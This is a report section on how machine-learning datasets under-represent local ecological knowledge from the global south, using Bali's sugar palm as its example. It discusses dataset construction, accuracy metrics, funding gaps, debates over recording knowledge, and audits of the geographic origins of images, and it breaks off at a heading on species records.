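# Whose Knowledge Machine-Learning Datasets Capture: Local Ecological Knowledge and the North-South Divide in Data Collection

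## Local ecological knowledge and how a training dataset is made

Machine-learning models learn from examples. To build a program that names plants in photographs, engineers gather many photographs, attach a name to each, and adjust the program until its answers match the names. The collection is called a training dataset, and each attached name is a label. Well-funded universities and companies in rich countries assembled most of the datasets in common use, and they collected pictures mainly from the internet. Much of what people elsewhere know about plants, animals and land has never been put online, and some of it has never been written down.

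Local ecological knowledge is what people know about the plants, animals and land around them from living and working there. They often pass it on by word of mouth. Examples include a fisher's sense of where a species gathers in a given month and a healer's recipe. Aswani, Lemahieu and Sauer (2018), in *Global trends of local ecological knowledge and future implications*, describe it as something societies develop over time in their dealings with nature and that keeps changing as both change. Much of it is informal. Böhlen and Sujarwo (2020), in *Return to Bali*, point out that it rests on personal and shared experience, including experiments that may run over several generations, and they call how to represent it the hardest question in their project.

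The term "local ecological knowledge" overlaps with two others. "Traditional ecological knowledge" emphasises that the knowledge is passed down through generations, and "Indigenous knowledge" emphasises the people who hold it. (No definition of Indigenous Peoples is universally accepted; United Nations guidance relies mainly on people identifying themselves as Indigenous and on a community accepting them.) A family that moved into a valley thirty years ago may have detailed knowledge of its soils that fits neither term. Local ecological knowledge is the broadest of the three because it includes any ecological knowledge that comes from living in a place.

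Ethnobotany is the study of how people know, name and use plants. Ethnobotanists have traditionally interviewed villagers in person, recorded them on tape or film or in notebooks, and interpreted the material by hand. Ethnobotany is a branch of ethnobiology, which also covers animals and whole landscapes. In *The global relevance of locally grounded ethnobiology*, Fernández-Llamazares, Teixidor-Toneu and colleagues (2024) describe ethnobiology as strong because researchers gather and interpret the data locally. They argue for combining local studies into global ones, but warn that this can strip the knowledge of its context. The problem is especially acute for anyone who turns ethnobotany into training data, because a training dataset needs thousands of examples in one uniform format.

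Local ecological knowledge also changes over time. Ecologists at Sun Yat-sen University in China studied how, using 473 published case studies from around the world, and released their data in May 2026 under the title *Local ecological knowledge systems worldwide follow distinct pathways of change* (2026). They divided local knowledge into six dimensions: factual observation, management of land and species, past and current uses, ethics and values, culture and identity, and cosmology. The six come from a framework written for traditional ecological knowledge, which suggests that the two terms overlap. For each case, the researchers recorded whether each dimension had survived, and the order in which 33 threatening factors (such as language loss or market participation) and 6 protective ones had taken effect. They then searched for recurring sequences. They counted a rule of the form "A, then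 B" only if B followed in at least 70% of the sequences that contained A, and if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that share was above 50%.

The pathways differed between dimensions, but the same large pressures lay behind many of them. In a conference abstract on the work, *Decoding the complex processes of local ecological knowledge loss or retention worldwide*, Fang, Lee and colleagues (2026) write that top-down government, market integration and validating knowledge only by scientific standards often speed up loss. They also found many communities reorganising their practices and reviving others. The method shows the order in which changes tend to happen but does not establish cause. The cases also come from the published literature, and researchers may well pick villages where they already suspect a decline. There is evidence of a decline in Bali, where earlier fieldwork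 cited by Böhlen and Sujarwo found that younger people in traditional villages know less than their elders about food and health plants.

### The sugar palm

Local ecological knowledge in Bali includes the uses of the sugar palm (*Arenga pinnata*), which Böhlen and Sujarwo list for each part of the plant. The palm is a cultural keystone species there, meaning that much of the community's way of life depends on it.

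| Part of the palm | What people get from it |
|---|---|
| Young leaves | Cigarette paper, salad |
| Sap of the male flower stalks | Fresh drink, wine, vinegar, sugar |
| Flowers | Food for honeybees |
| Stem | Building material; a staple food from the inner stem |
| Fruit | Food, after boiling |
| Fibres of the leaf sheaths | Rope, brooms, roofing |
| Roots | A decoction against kidney and urinary stones |

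Several of these uses depend on timing. The leaves have to be young, and the sap comes only from a palm that has flowered. Timing also matters for other plants on the island. People eat the young shoots of petung bamboo and build with the grown stems. A photograph labeled "sugar palm" identifies the plant but records nothing from the right-hand column of the table. It covers only a small part of factual observation, one of the six dimensions in the worldwide study, and none of the other five.

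### From a list of categories to a tested model

Most of these datasets are used for supervised learning, in which each training example includes the answer the model should give. Making such a dataset takes roughly six steps, and local knowledge can be lost at any of them, usually without anyone deciding to leave it out.

People making a training dataset first have to choose its categories. ImageNet, the best-known image dataset, has more than 20,000, taken from a variant of WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. CoCo, another standard dataset, has 80. If the only category for palms is "palm tree", sugar palms and coconut palms get the same label. A list of species names would separate them, but it would still not show whether a palm is ready for tapping, which is what matters to a tapper.

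The next step is collection, where the choice of instrument limits what the collectors can later know. Ciston (2025), in a guide to working critically with datasets, gives the example of photographing faces in infrared, which records heat but loses eye colour. An ordinary photograph of a sugar palm shows the crown and trunk but not the roots, and it cannot show the taste of the sap. Season also matters because not all plants flower at the same time, and the plant dataset that Böhlen and Sujarwo made in Bali covers only the wet months. Collectors who search the internet don't choose the season or village, because other people did so when they decided what to photograph and upload.

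A person who knows the plant would be most useful at the labelling step, but developers have often given this work to strangers to save money. Of six popular image datasets that Böhlen and Sujarwo compare, four relied at least partly on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and a fifth used other paid participants. They worry that information is lost when the person who took the picture and the person who labels it do not share a cultural background. A labeller who has never seen a sugar palm will probably write "palm" or "coconut". If each image gets only one label, even an expert who knows seven uses for the plant can enter only its name. Multi-label classification, which allows several labels per image, reduces this problem, but only if the list of labels includes uses such as "rope" and "roofing".

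Developers clean a dataset by deleting blurred and duplicate pictures, dropping categories with too few examples, and settling disagreements between labellers, often by majority vote. Voting makes labels more reliable for things that most labellers recognise, but it tends to discard correct names that only a few know. If three labellers work separately, each with a 30% chance of recognising a sugar palm, and the developers keep whatever name at least two of them give, they keep the right name only 21.6% of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³). For an object that each labeller recognises 90% of the time, they keep the right name 97.2% of the time.

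In training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its errors on the examples small. For an image classifier the quantity to reduce is usually

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where N is the number of images, xᵢ is one image, yᵢ its label, and p the probability that the model gives to that label. Two things follow from the formula. Every image has the same weight, so if 50 images out of 100,000 show sugar palms, they make up one two-thousandth of the sum, and the computer can bring L down a long way while getting nearly all of them wrong. And the probabilities are spread over the categories on the list and add up to one. A plant that is not on the list still gets an answer, often a confident one, and the answer is always wrong. Developers can soften the first effect by giving rare examples extra weight. Many also start from a model already trained on a large general dataset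 (pre-training) and adjust it on a smaller specific one (fine-tuning), which saves a great deal of data but carries over habits from the general collection.

The last step is evaluation. Developers normally divide a dataset into three parts. They train the model on the largest part, use the validation data to compare design choices, and hold back the test data until the end. Ciston likens these to a student's study guide, practice tests and final exam. But the same people produce the training and test data, and when both come from the same collection, they have the same gaps. A model can therefore do very well on the test data and still fail in a Balinese forest garden.

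When a machine-learning model does not fit the place where it is used, its answers still look just as expert, so the failure is not visible on the surface. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) contrasts this with a tractor designed for thousand-acre fields of a single crop. Anybody can see that the tractor does not fit an African smallholding of under an acre, planted with cassava, sorghum and millet.

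### Three kinds of absence

The losses along the way amount to three different problems, and confusing them leads people to expect too much of a remedy.

The simplest way a dataset can miss local ecological knowledge is that nobody collected data in the place itself. For example, a dataset might include the category "sugar palm" but only have photographs from botanical gardens in Florida, with clipped lawns behind the trees. Specialists use the term "distribution shift" for this kind of mismatch between the data used to train a model and the data it is later used on. Researchers can detect it by counting how many images come from each place or by testing the model on pictures from Bali. Adding more pictures from Bali to the training data should help.

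A category can also be missing from the list. Adding more pictures alone does not help, because the model has no correct label to choose. Somebody has to find the gap by comparing the list with an inventory that local people would recognise as complete. The developers must then change the list, collect new data and retrain the model. A botanist and a palm tapper may also disagree about how finely to divide the list.

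Uses and meanings that no label records are the hardest gaps to notice. A dataset might hold ten thousand good photographs of Balinese sugar palms, all labelled with the correct species, and contain nothing about sugar, rope or kidney stones. An accuracy test on species names will not reveal this, because it can only compare a model's answers with existing labels. Extra labels could record some of what is missing, such as the part of the plant or its stage of growth, but not all of it. Böhlen and Sujarwo say they have yet to find a way to represent what happens to plants in cooking, or the role of devotional practice in how Balinese people use them.

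### Measures of accuracy, and what an average hides

Tests of image recognition often report top-1 accuracy, the share of test examples on which the model's first guess is right, or top-1 error, the share on which it is wrong. Both measures count every example equally, so they are a poor guide to how well a model recognizes rare things. If 100 of 1,000 photographs show a sugar palm, a program that always answers "no sugar palm" is right 90% of the time but never identifies a sugar palm.

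Precision and recall describe such cases better. Precision is the share of detections that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that the model finds. If a model flags 80 of the 1,000 photographs and 60 of those do show the palm, its precision is 60/80, or 0.75, and its recall is 60/100, or 0.60. The F1 score (also called the F-measure) combines the two as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67.

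F1 runs from 0 to 1, and because it is a harmonic mean, it is pulled towards the lower of precision and recall. A model with perfect precision that finds only one palm in ten gets an F1 of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.55. In the example, the model makes 60 mistakes in 1,000, so its plain accuracy is 94%, but its F1 is 0.67. Its makers can choose which figure to publish.

Averages over regions can mislead in the same way. Suppose 95% of the test images come from a region where the model is right 90% of the time, and 5% from a region where it is right 40% of the time. The reported accuracy is

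0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%.

Readers can't tell from the 87.5% figure that people in the second region get a wrong answer more often than a right one. The figure also gives little incentive to attend to that region, because if accuracy there fell by half, to 20%, the published figure would drop by only one point. If the testers had left the second region out, the test would have been worse, but they would have reported a higher figure of 90%.

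The obvious solution is to report each region's result separately, or to average the regions with equal weight, which here gives 65%. This works only if each region has enough images. In a test of 1,000 images, the second region supplies only 50, so the 95% margin of error around its 40% is about 14 points either way, compared with about 2 points for the first region, which supplies 950. The test would still detect a gap of fifty points but might miss a gap of ten.

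### Who can afford to make a dataset

Each of the six steps takes money and equipment, and research settings differ widely in both. Technology and capital gradients are the differences between settings in equipment, connectivity, money and technical staff. World Bank figures published in 2026 give an idea of their size. In 2024, about a quarter of people in low-income countries and about half in lower-middle-income countries used the internet, against 93% in high-income countries. Fewer than half of people in low-income countries had electricity in 2023. A typical smartphone in those countries costs about 60% of a month's income, compared with about 4% in high-income countries, and a fixed internet subscription limited to 5 gigabytes costs 29%. High-definition phone video uses roughly 100 megabytes a minute, so that subscription would allow a researcher to upload perhaps fifty minutes of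 video.

The gap in computing is larger still. Five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) expect to invest about $775 billion in 2026, more than half of Indonesia's yearly economic output, mostly to build and run AI. The hardware for one supercomputer in the United States, xAI's Colossus, had cost over $7 billion by June 2025. These sums are for large general models. A plant classifier is still feasible, because predictive models, which sort or forecast, may need no more than a laptop, free software and local data, according to the World Bank. For a project on the sugar palm, local data is scarce, and so is money for the wages and travel of the people who collect and label it.

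The World Bank reports that many developing countries underfund their statistical offices. Most of the community groups that build datasets in neglected languages and fields rely on volunteers and on grants that may not be renewed. Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues observe that western scientists in the global north often hold the funds for large comparative projects, so they tend to become the directors and control the decisions. In dataset work, those decisions include which categories to list. A villager who joins after the list is made can supply pictures and names for it but has little say in whether it has a column for uses.

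"Global north" and "global south" are rough labels for the two ends of these gradients, the first for richer, research-heavy countries and the second for lower- and middle-income ones. The labels are convenient but hide large differences within each group. In upper-middle-income countries 95% of adults own a mobile phone, the same share as in high-income countries, compared with 63% in low-income countries, so on this measure the main gap is within the south. China, usually counted as part of the south, is home to many of the leading AI companies. India had more AI-related activity in 2025 on GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, than any rich country in the World Bank's comparison except the United States. It also had the second-largest number of leading AI researchers and inventors, about 50,000, though it loses more of them to emigration than any other country in the count. Differences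 inside a country can be as wide as those between countries. For example, a software firm in Bangalore and a healer in an Indian hill village have very little equipment in common. The north also has local ecological knowledge that no dataset holds, such as that of Sámi reindeer herders in Norway and crab fishers in Maine.

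## Arguments about being left out of datasets and about being included

Few people deny that the standard datasets have gaps, but there is disagreement about who is worse off because of the gaps and whether filling them would help. For example, a healer whose remedies appear in no dataset may be harmed by the omission or may benefit from it.

### Absence as a harm

Critics of machine learning in America and Europe mostly worry about what happens to people who are in the data, with surveillance the best-documented example. Böhlen and Sujarwo argue that the problem for emerging economies is instead having no place in machine learning at all. They speak of a right of representation and argue that whatever lacks formal representation in machine learning will have "no defensible rights" in this century's knowledge society.

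The original argument about being left out is only a few sentences long, so this paragraph fills in some of its steps. Governments, banks and companies increasingly use digital records, and models trained on them, to make decisions. A practice that appears in no record plays no part in those decisions, and people cannot correct an entry that does not exist. Suppose an official uses a model to sort land into "cropland", "forest" and "unused". One family in the Balinese village of Bukian has held a forest plot for more than seven generations and grows cacao, taro and sugar palms on it. Even if nobody meant the family any harm, the model might well classify the plot as unused, and the family would find no category that describes it correctly.

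As a claim about law, "no defensible rights" goes too far. Communities defended land and customs long before anyone trained a model, and courts can still hear witnesses. It is more plausible that absence from datasets makes a right harder to defend, because the holders must produce for themselves the evidence that other people can get from a database. Even this weaker claim depends on how much officials come to rely on models, which Böhlen and Sujarwo do not try to show.

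Bali's history, which they recount, is also evidence against any simple link between being represented and being better off. The Balinese have been highly visible since the 1930s in images made by outsiders. The anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson published more than 700 annotated photographs from their fieldwork in one village. A 1932 documentary, *Virgins of Bali*, showed topless Balinese women when Hollywood banned the nudity of white women, and it did a great deal to make the island a tourist destination. Tourism brought income but left the island almost totally reliant on tourists, which did enormous damage when the pandemic stopped travel in 2020.

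Böhlen and Sujarwo are themselves wary of visibility. They warn that tagging images with the locations phones can record invites misuse. A public map of rare medicinal plants would help poachers as well as botanists. So the right they have in mind seems to be a right to be included on terms people have some say in, which is much harder to deliver than a right to have everything recorded.

### Inclusion without control

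Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development*, think most people in the south will not get a say over the terms of their inclusion. Institutions in rich countries can include them by collecting their pictures and hiring them to label data. But the people who lead a project decide what to build and keep most of the money, and collecting or labelling data rarely leads to a leadership job. Inclusion can therefore grow for years without shifting decisions or profits to the south. Since wealth tends to attract more wealth, the gap may even widen. Chan and colleagues conclude that the aim should be to redistribute power, and that adding participants is not enough.

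As part of their evidence, they cite a study of Amazon's Mechanical Turk in which workers earned a median of about $2 an hour and only 4% earned more than the American federal minimum wage of $7.25. Much of the shortfall came from unpaid time spent looking for tasks or doing work that clients then rejected. Workers at Samasource, a labelling company that recruits in Africa, earned about $8 a day, while the company made $19 million in 2019. The work teaches few technical skills, and labellers on anonymous platforms never meet the clients, who might otherwise have offered them training or a better job.

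Chan and colleagues acknowledge that $8 a day may be a living wage in some places, and comparing a daily wage with a company's yearly income does not show what share the workers received. They also write that fewer than 2% of Mechanical Turk's workers come from the global south, but they place the vast majority in the United States and India, so the figure is true only if India is not counted as part of the south.

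Their evidence about leadership is stronger. In a ranking of countries by papers at two of the main machine-learning conferences in 2020, the highest-placed country from Latin America, Africa or Southeast Asia was Vietnam, at 27th. Researchers at Georgetown University counted 62 AI laboratories belonging to Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, of which only four were in Africa. They found that 68% of the laboratories were outside the United States but 68% of the staff were inside it, so the average laboratory abroad had less than a quarter of the staff of the average American one. These numbers are now old, and they are a poor guide to India's present strength in AI research.

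Chan and colleagues compare this with colonial trade, in which colonised peoples supplied labour and raw materials while Europeans kept banking, insurance and industry. The comparison fits the division of labour better than it fits the goods. Unlike a country that exports copper, a healer who describes a remedy still has it afterwards, but can lose the advantage of being one of the few people who know it.

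Scientists call one version of this problem "helicopter science" or "parachute science". Researchers from a rich country fly in, gather data or samples with local help, and fly home to analyse and publish them, leaving little credit or training behind. Ecology has a long record of this. In *A synergistic future for AI and ecology*, Han, Varshney and colleagues (2023) trace the field's roots to colonialism, when protecting nature often served as a reason for controlling it. Researchers can now gather data without travelling, because villagers can film plants on their phones and upload the videos.

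The Bali project only partly fits the description, since Sujarwo worked at the Indonesian Institute of Sciences and the project paid its local collectors. But its twelve-step routine for adding plants begins with choosing the species, and contacting the local team comes second. The gardeners who shared their knowledge are acknowledged but not listed as authors. Böhlen and Sujarwo say that communities should have more agency over the project's scope and limits, and that the project still needs better ways of returning its results to the public.

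Chan and colleagues want employers to train labellers to work on the models and to bring local residents into management. They also want governments to protect and subsidise young AI industries until they can compete abroad, as South Korea once did with electronics and steel. They admit that this policy has failed in countries that lacked skilled workers or a capable state.

NAIRA, a program developed in Colombia by the Humboldt Institute in Bogotá and the University of Antioquia, is a small example of model-building in the global south. It sorts photographs from automatic wildlife cameras and recognises 20 mammal genera and the presence of birds in general. Cañas, Parra-Guevara and colleagues (2025), in *Inteligencia Artificial para la conservación y uso sostenible de la biodiversidad*, present it as part of a view from Colombia, because they find that published thinking about AI and conservation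 comes from the global north. But people in a fishing village may have no more say over the categories chosen by a national institute in the capital than over Google's, and moving power from one country to another does not solve that problem.

A further, practical reply to Chan and colleagues is that a farmer with a diseased crop may care much more about whether an app recognises the disease than about who owns the app. Better local data could improve recognition even if all the profits went to California. Chan and colleagues accept that representative data matter but deny that such data would settle the question of who benefits, and the farmer's example does not show otherwise.

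### What recording does to knowledge

Better pay and local laboratories would largely address these complaints, but they would do less about an older objection that recording local knowledge changes it and gives control to whoever records it.

In the early 1990s, development specialists who admired indigenous knowledge wanted to store it in national and international archives, so that a technique from one place could solve a problem in another. Agrawal (1995) argues in *Dismantling the Divide Between Indigenous and Scientific Knowledge* that this would defeat its own purpose. People keep such knowledge useful by using it and changing it as their needs change, whereas an archive records it at one date, apart from that use. The people who select, classify and check the records, usually against scientific standards, gain control over what counts as knowledge. The archive also favours users who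 can travel, read western languages and handle databases. It is therefore likely to fail, and if it succeeds, it will mainly serve outsiders, while the poor lose some control over their knowledge. "Knowledge freely available to all does not benefit all equally," Agrawal writes, citing drug companies that had used ethnobotany. Of the three international centres behind the main journal on indigenous knowledge, two were in the Netherlands and one was in Iowa.

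A training dataset is an archive of this kind. Developers could answer that they can keep adding to a dataset, and Böhlen and Sujarwo designed theirs to grow. Additions help keep a dataset current, but they don't change who controls it. Agrawal expected archivists to update their collections constantly and thought this would give purpose only to "a battery of elite data gatherers and analysers".

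Most of Agrawal's article argues against the idea that indigenous knowledge is too special to write down. Farmers experiment, scientists depend on their surroundings, and the two kinds of knowledge have mixed since at least the fifteenth century, so Agrawal sees no clean line between them. Agrawal's complaint is about power, and the proposed remedy is to preserve knowledge where people use it, which means giving them control of their land and resources and the right to decide who may use what they know. The model is seed conservation, where biologists had come to see seed banks as a worse way to preserve variety than growing crops where they originated. Agrawal concedes that nobody understands very well how to do the same for knowledge, and that outsiders would have to pay more for it.

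The anthropologist Paul Nadasdy watched hunters and government biologists in Canada's Yukon Territory try, and fail, to pool what they knew about a declining population of Dall sheep. *Hunters and Bureaucrats* (Nadasdy 2003) draws on his long fieldwork with the Kluane First Nation in Burwash Landing, a village of about 70 people. According to his *Reevaluating the Co-Management Success Story* (2003), a wildlife agency cannot use a person's life experience as it stands, so somebody has to translate it into "numbers and lines on maps". The agency's form has room for a count and a location, but not for everything a hunter may know about a herd after decades of walking the same mountains.

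To take part in joint management, the villagers also had to set up offices and learn to speak like officials, which wore away some of the way of life that joint management was supposed to protect. Nadasdy, in *The Anti-politics of TEK* (traditional ecological knowledge), suspects that it may even prevent the changes its supporters hope for. The same could happen to a village that joins a dataset project if people start to describe their plants in whatever way the labelling screen allows.

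Nadasdy's evidence is detailed, but it comes mostly from one small community, so it shows how an attempt to combine knowledge can go wrong but not how often this happens. Han and colleagues mention an attempt that went better in the Arctic, where scientists used Indigenous people's detailed understanding of snow and sea ice to decide how to collect drone and satellite data for a study of ringed seals. That knowledge shaped the research from the start.

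A more basic reply is that all field data lose something in recording. A biologist's observations from a summer in the mountains are also reduced to numbers and lines on maps. Wenzel (1999), in *Traditional Ecological Knowledge and Inuit*, concludes that such knowledge does not differ in quality from other scientific data and that researchers should analyse it by the same rules. Wenzel does ask for closer ethical care than researchers have usually taken, because the knowledge is often tied to particular individuals, but doubts that intellectual property rights would serve Inuit or researchers in the long run. If Wenzel is right, careful recorders can reduce the losses, though they would still be putting the hunter's knowledge into a format that the biologist's profession chose.

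The Indian government's databases of traditional medicine, including Ayurveda, show that the format of such databases matters and can both harm and protect the knowledge they record. *Database as an Experiment* describes critics' complaint that the compilers took Ayurveda's complex preparations apart and rearranged them as single botanical units, which suit the global drug industry. The same format can also protect a remedy, because a patent examiner who finds it in India's Traditional Knowledge Digital Library has grounds to reject a company's claim to have invented it.

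The best argument for recording local knowledge is that some of it is dying out. If only three old people in a village know how to prepare a root against kidney stones, and no young person is learning it, waiting for land reform means losing the recipe. Even a poor record is better than none, because later generations can ignore it if they wish, and by then nobody who knew the recipe will be alive to ask. Agrawal answered this argument by saying that an archive would be a "mausoleum", since knowledge cannot survive there if the people themselves disappear.

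That answer works better for skills than for facts. A written recipe may be quite usable fifty years later, but a written account of how a tapper judges by looking that a palm is ready probably would not be. The argument from urgency has a weakness too, because nobody can take a recipe back once the dataset containing it is on the internet. Urgency is a reason to record the three old people soon, and perhaps to leave the recording with their village, but not to put it in a public training set.

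### Models and the range of what people know

Even if everyone consented and the labels were excellent, models could still reduce the variety of what people know because of how they use rare material.

In a recent experiment, Hintze and colleagues connected two models in a loop, one that generates a picture from a description and one that describes a picture. They ran 700 loops from different starting descriptions, each for about a hundred rounds. Nearly all drifted towards a dozen or so stock scenes, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. Safir, Blackwell and Debnath (2026), in *Resisting epistemic loss in AI image generation*, take this as a sign of a wider danger they call "epistemic loss", the erosion of worldviews and ways of knowing under the pressure of largely western assumptions. They think artists in the global south are especially exposed to it.

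They take the mechanism from Andrew Peterson's *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (2025). Peterson argues that a model's output lies closer to the centre of the distribution than its training data, however varied that data is. People can seek out unusual information if they think it valuable, but a model cannot choose what it is trained on. If most people rely on models, and later models are trained on the output of earlier ones, rare knowledge becomes rarer with each round. Peterson calls this "knowledge collapse".

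A made-up case shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that 60% of all texts about the sugar palm concern sugar, 30% roofing and 10% kidney stones, and that a model picks its topic in proportion to the square of each share:

qᵢ = pᵢ² / Σ pⱼ²,

where pᵢ is a topic's share of the texts and qᵢ its share of the model's answers. (Developers get this effect on a single choice by setting a model's "temperature", which controls how varied its answers are, to one half.) Kidney stones fall from 10% of the texts to about 2% of the answers. If the next model learns only from those answers, they fall to 0.07%, or fewer than one answer in a thousand.

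The collapse depends heavily on later rounds using only texts written by the model. If half the texts in every later round come from people who know the palm at first hand, in the original proportions, the share of texts about kidney stones settles at about 5%. The model still mentions them only about four times in a thousand, but anyone who looks beyond the model can find them. Peterson's argument therefore depends on people no longer looking beyond the model, so it matters how much easier it is to ask a model than a neighbour. Where few people are online, most local knowledge still passes by word of mouth, without going through a model. Models might even help people find rare knowledge by translating it or leading them to sources they would never have found otherwise.

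Safir and colleagues tried to reproduce works by SM Sultan, a Bangladeshi painter of rural life, with the image generator DALL-E 3. It badly misdrew everyday things such as the *boti* (a curved kitchen blade fixed to a stand) and the *gamcha* (a cotton cloth). It also lost much of Sultan's style and of the stories in his paintings. Writing longer descriptions, writing in the artist's own language and asking ChatGPT for help did not solve the problem. When the researchers showed the results to trained Bangladeshi artists, some said that AI tools already limited their imagination, though they had not been sure how.

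This is good evidence that one image generator depicted one painter's world badly, but weaker evidence that people are losing knowledge. To show that loss, researchers would have to follow artists or palm tappers over several years and compare those who use AI tools with those who do not. Sultan's paintings are also only distantly related to ecology, although there is little reason to trust a model that cannot draw a *boti* with a rarer tool.

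Safir and colleagues reject larger datasets as the default solution and so disagree with those who think absence is the main problem. They want communities to look after their own data and artists to bargain collectively with the companies. The disagreement depends partly on whether a few thousand good pictures of Bangladeshi kitchens would be enough for models to get the *boti* right. If so, more data is a sensible first step, but it is not enough if models still favour dominant imagery afterwards.

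### The facts these arguments depend on

Each argument rests on claims that somebody could check, and a person could accept one of them and reject the rest.

| Argument | Factual claims it depends on | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Absence is a harm | Models work worse for people missing from the data, and institutions rely on those models | Models do equally well on places and practices they have rarely met |
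| Inclusion is not enough | Data work seldom leads to decisions, better jobs or a larger share of the income | Labellers and collectors regularly move into running projects |
| Recording shifts control | Records lose what made the knowledge useful, or benefit outsiders more than its holders | Communities use the records themselves and can refuse other users |
| Models narrow what people know | Answers are less varied than the training data, and people give up other sources | Users of models know as many local practices as non-users, or more |

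Arguments such as Agrawal's and Peterson's can define a harm, but measuring it requires counts of what the datasets contain and tests of the models trained on them. Without these, nobody can tell how many Balinese plants a model gets wrong, or whether it gets English ones wrong just as often.

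## Counts of where images, species records and texts come from

The most direct way to look for gaps in a dataset is to work out where each item came from and count the items from each place. This is difficult for images because most pictures on the web have no reliable record of where they were taken. Auditors have to infer the location from other information, such as captions, and any method they use leaves some items out.

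### Images

Early audits of image datasets mostly relied on locations from the photo-sharing site Flickr or similar services. In 2017 Shreya Shankar and colleagues traced about 45% of the pictures in ImageNet to the United States, and they found a similar skew in Open Images, a Google dataset. Terrance DeVries and colleagues confirmed in 2019 that such datasets overrepresented North America and Europe.

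Image generators now learn from far larger collections of captioned pictures from across the web. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) examined three of them: Re-LAION2B-en, DataComp1B and Conceptual Captions 12M. They chose 20 common things, such as houses, kitchens, beaches and flags. From each dataset, they took up to a million captions containing the word for each thing.

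Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash first picked out any place name in a caption. A program then looked up the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a database of place names, and Gemini used them to choose a country. The lookup helps with names such as Cambridge, which exists in both Britain and the United States. The team then discarded pictures that did not show the thing in question, since a caption about a house may belong to a picture of the people in it. To do this, they trained a separate classifier on about 600 pictures of each thing, each judged by three paid workers. The classifier's F1 score was 0.88.

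Across the three datasets, 48.0% of the images whose location the team could identify come from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, 3.8% from African countries and 1.8% from South American countries. The table compares each continent's share of the images, averaged over the three datasets, with its share of world population in 2025 according to United Nations estimates. A ratio of 1 means that the two shares are equal.

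| Continent | Share of located images | Share of world population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 5.2% | 0.6% | about 9 |
| North America (with Central America and the Caribbean) | 37.8% | 7.5% | 5.0 |
| Europe | 32.9% | 9.0% | 3.7 |
| South America | 1.8% | 5.3% | 0.34 |
| Asia | 18.7% | 58.7% | 0.32 |
| Africa | 3.8% | 18.8% | 0.20 |

The datasets hold about 25 times as many images per inhabitant from North America as from Africa. South America has the smallest share of the images, but Africa has fewer per inhabitant. Asia has no more images per inhabitant than South America.

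Some images should be compared with measures other than population, such as coastline for pictures of beaches. For eight of the things pictured, Basu and colleagues compared each country's share of images with its share of the things themselves, using figures such as numbers of households and lengths of coastline. They called a country underrepresented if it had less than two-thirds of the expected share of images, and on average 34% of countries were underrepresented in Re-LAION2B-en. Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti often were, while the United States was consistently overrepresented. Some of the measures are crude, such as the list of countries by average elevation used for mountains.

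The language model makes few mistakes in assigning countries. On 5,000 real captions that the team had labelled by hand, its precision was 0.91 and its recall 0.93. On 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about places in ten countries with small economies, such as Botswana, Yemen and Tajikistan, its precision was 0.95 and its recall 0.91. An older program for tagging place names had a recall of 0.21 on the Wikipedia sentences and 0.57 on the captions, so an audit that used it would have undercounted poor countries partly because of the program's errors. Even a low error rate can distort a small total. If 2% of the captions from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada were wrongly assigned to African countries, they would make up a quarter of Africa's count.

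A larger problem is that 55% to 58% of the captions name no usable place, so the count leaves out their pictures. The share is more than 80% for captions about kitchens and living rooms, but only 13% for those about islands in Re-LAION2B-en. For example, the count excludes a picture captioned "Kitchen and dining space" but includes an advertisement for kitchen worktops in Calgary. It therefore probably contains too much travel, advertising and property for sale, and too little ordinary domestic life.

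In Re-LAION2B-en, about 45% of captions name a place, and 3.7% of those name a place in Africa. Nobody knows where the other pictures come from, but about 31% of them would have to be African for Africa's share of the whole dataset to match its share of world population (0.45 × 3.7% + 0.55 × 31% ≈ 19%). That seems very unlikely. People may also be less inclined to name a place their readers already know. If so, a family in Ohio would leave out the place more often than a tourist in Nairobi, and the true American share would be higher than the counted one.

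The number of images from a country also rises with its gross domestic product, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Gross domestic product measures the size of the whole economy, and in Re-LAION2B-en the correlation with income per person is only 0.22. The size of an economy seems to matter much more than how rich its inhabitants are, although Basu and colleagues interpret the 0.82 as showing that wealthier countries appear more often. The United States has by far the most images and the largest economy, so it may account for a good part of the 0.82 correlation.

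Some of the missing pictures are online under captions in other languages. South America supplies 26.4% of the located images with Spanish captions, and Asia supplies 92.6% of those with Hindi captions. A developer who wants more pictures of Peru could start by adding Spanish captions. Adding another language will help less where people speak one with few web pages. The team tested only Spanish, Hindi, Greek and Japanese.

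More pictures of a country do not always mean more variety. The team measured variety with the Vendi score,

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the images, divided by the number of images. The score is roughly the number of distinct images in a collection. A hundred copies of one picture score 1, and a hundred pictures with nothing in common score 100. In Re-LAION2B-en, the correlation between a country's number of images and its score was a moderate 0.54. Norway had more images than Mexico but a lower score, because its pictures mostly showed mountains, scenic views and bridges. A researcher looking for what Norwegian farmers know about their pastures would gain little from another thousand fjords.

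None of the 20 things is a plant or an animal. The team also avoided broad categories such as food and festivals, because these take different forms in different cultures. That makes countries easier to compare, but it leaves out much of what people know locally. A picture's location also doesn't establish whose view of a place it shows. Basu and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that African photographs on Flickr often reflected Western perspectives.

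A low count also does not prove that a model fails in a country. A few hundred pictures of beaches might be enough because beaches look similar in many places, but a kitchen in rural Cambodia may look like nothing else in the dataset. Determining whether a model works in a country requires testing it on pictures from that country.

### Species records

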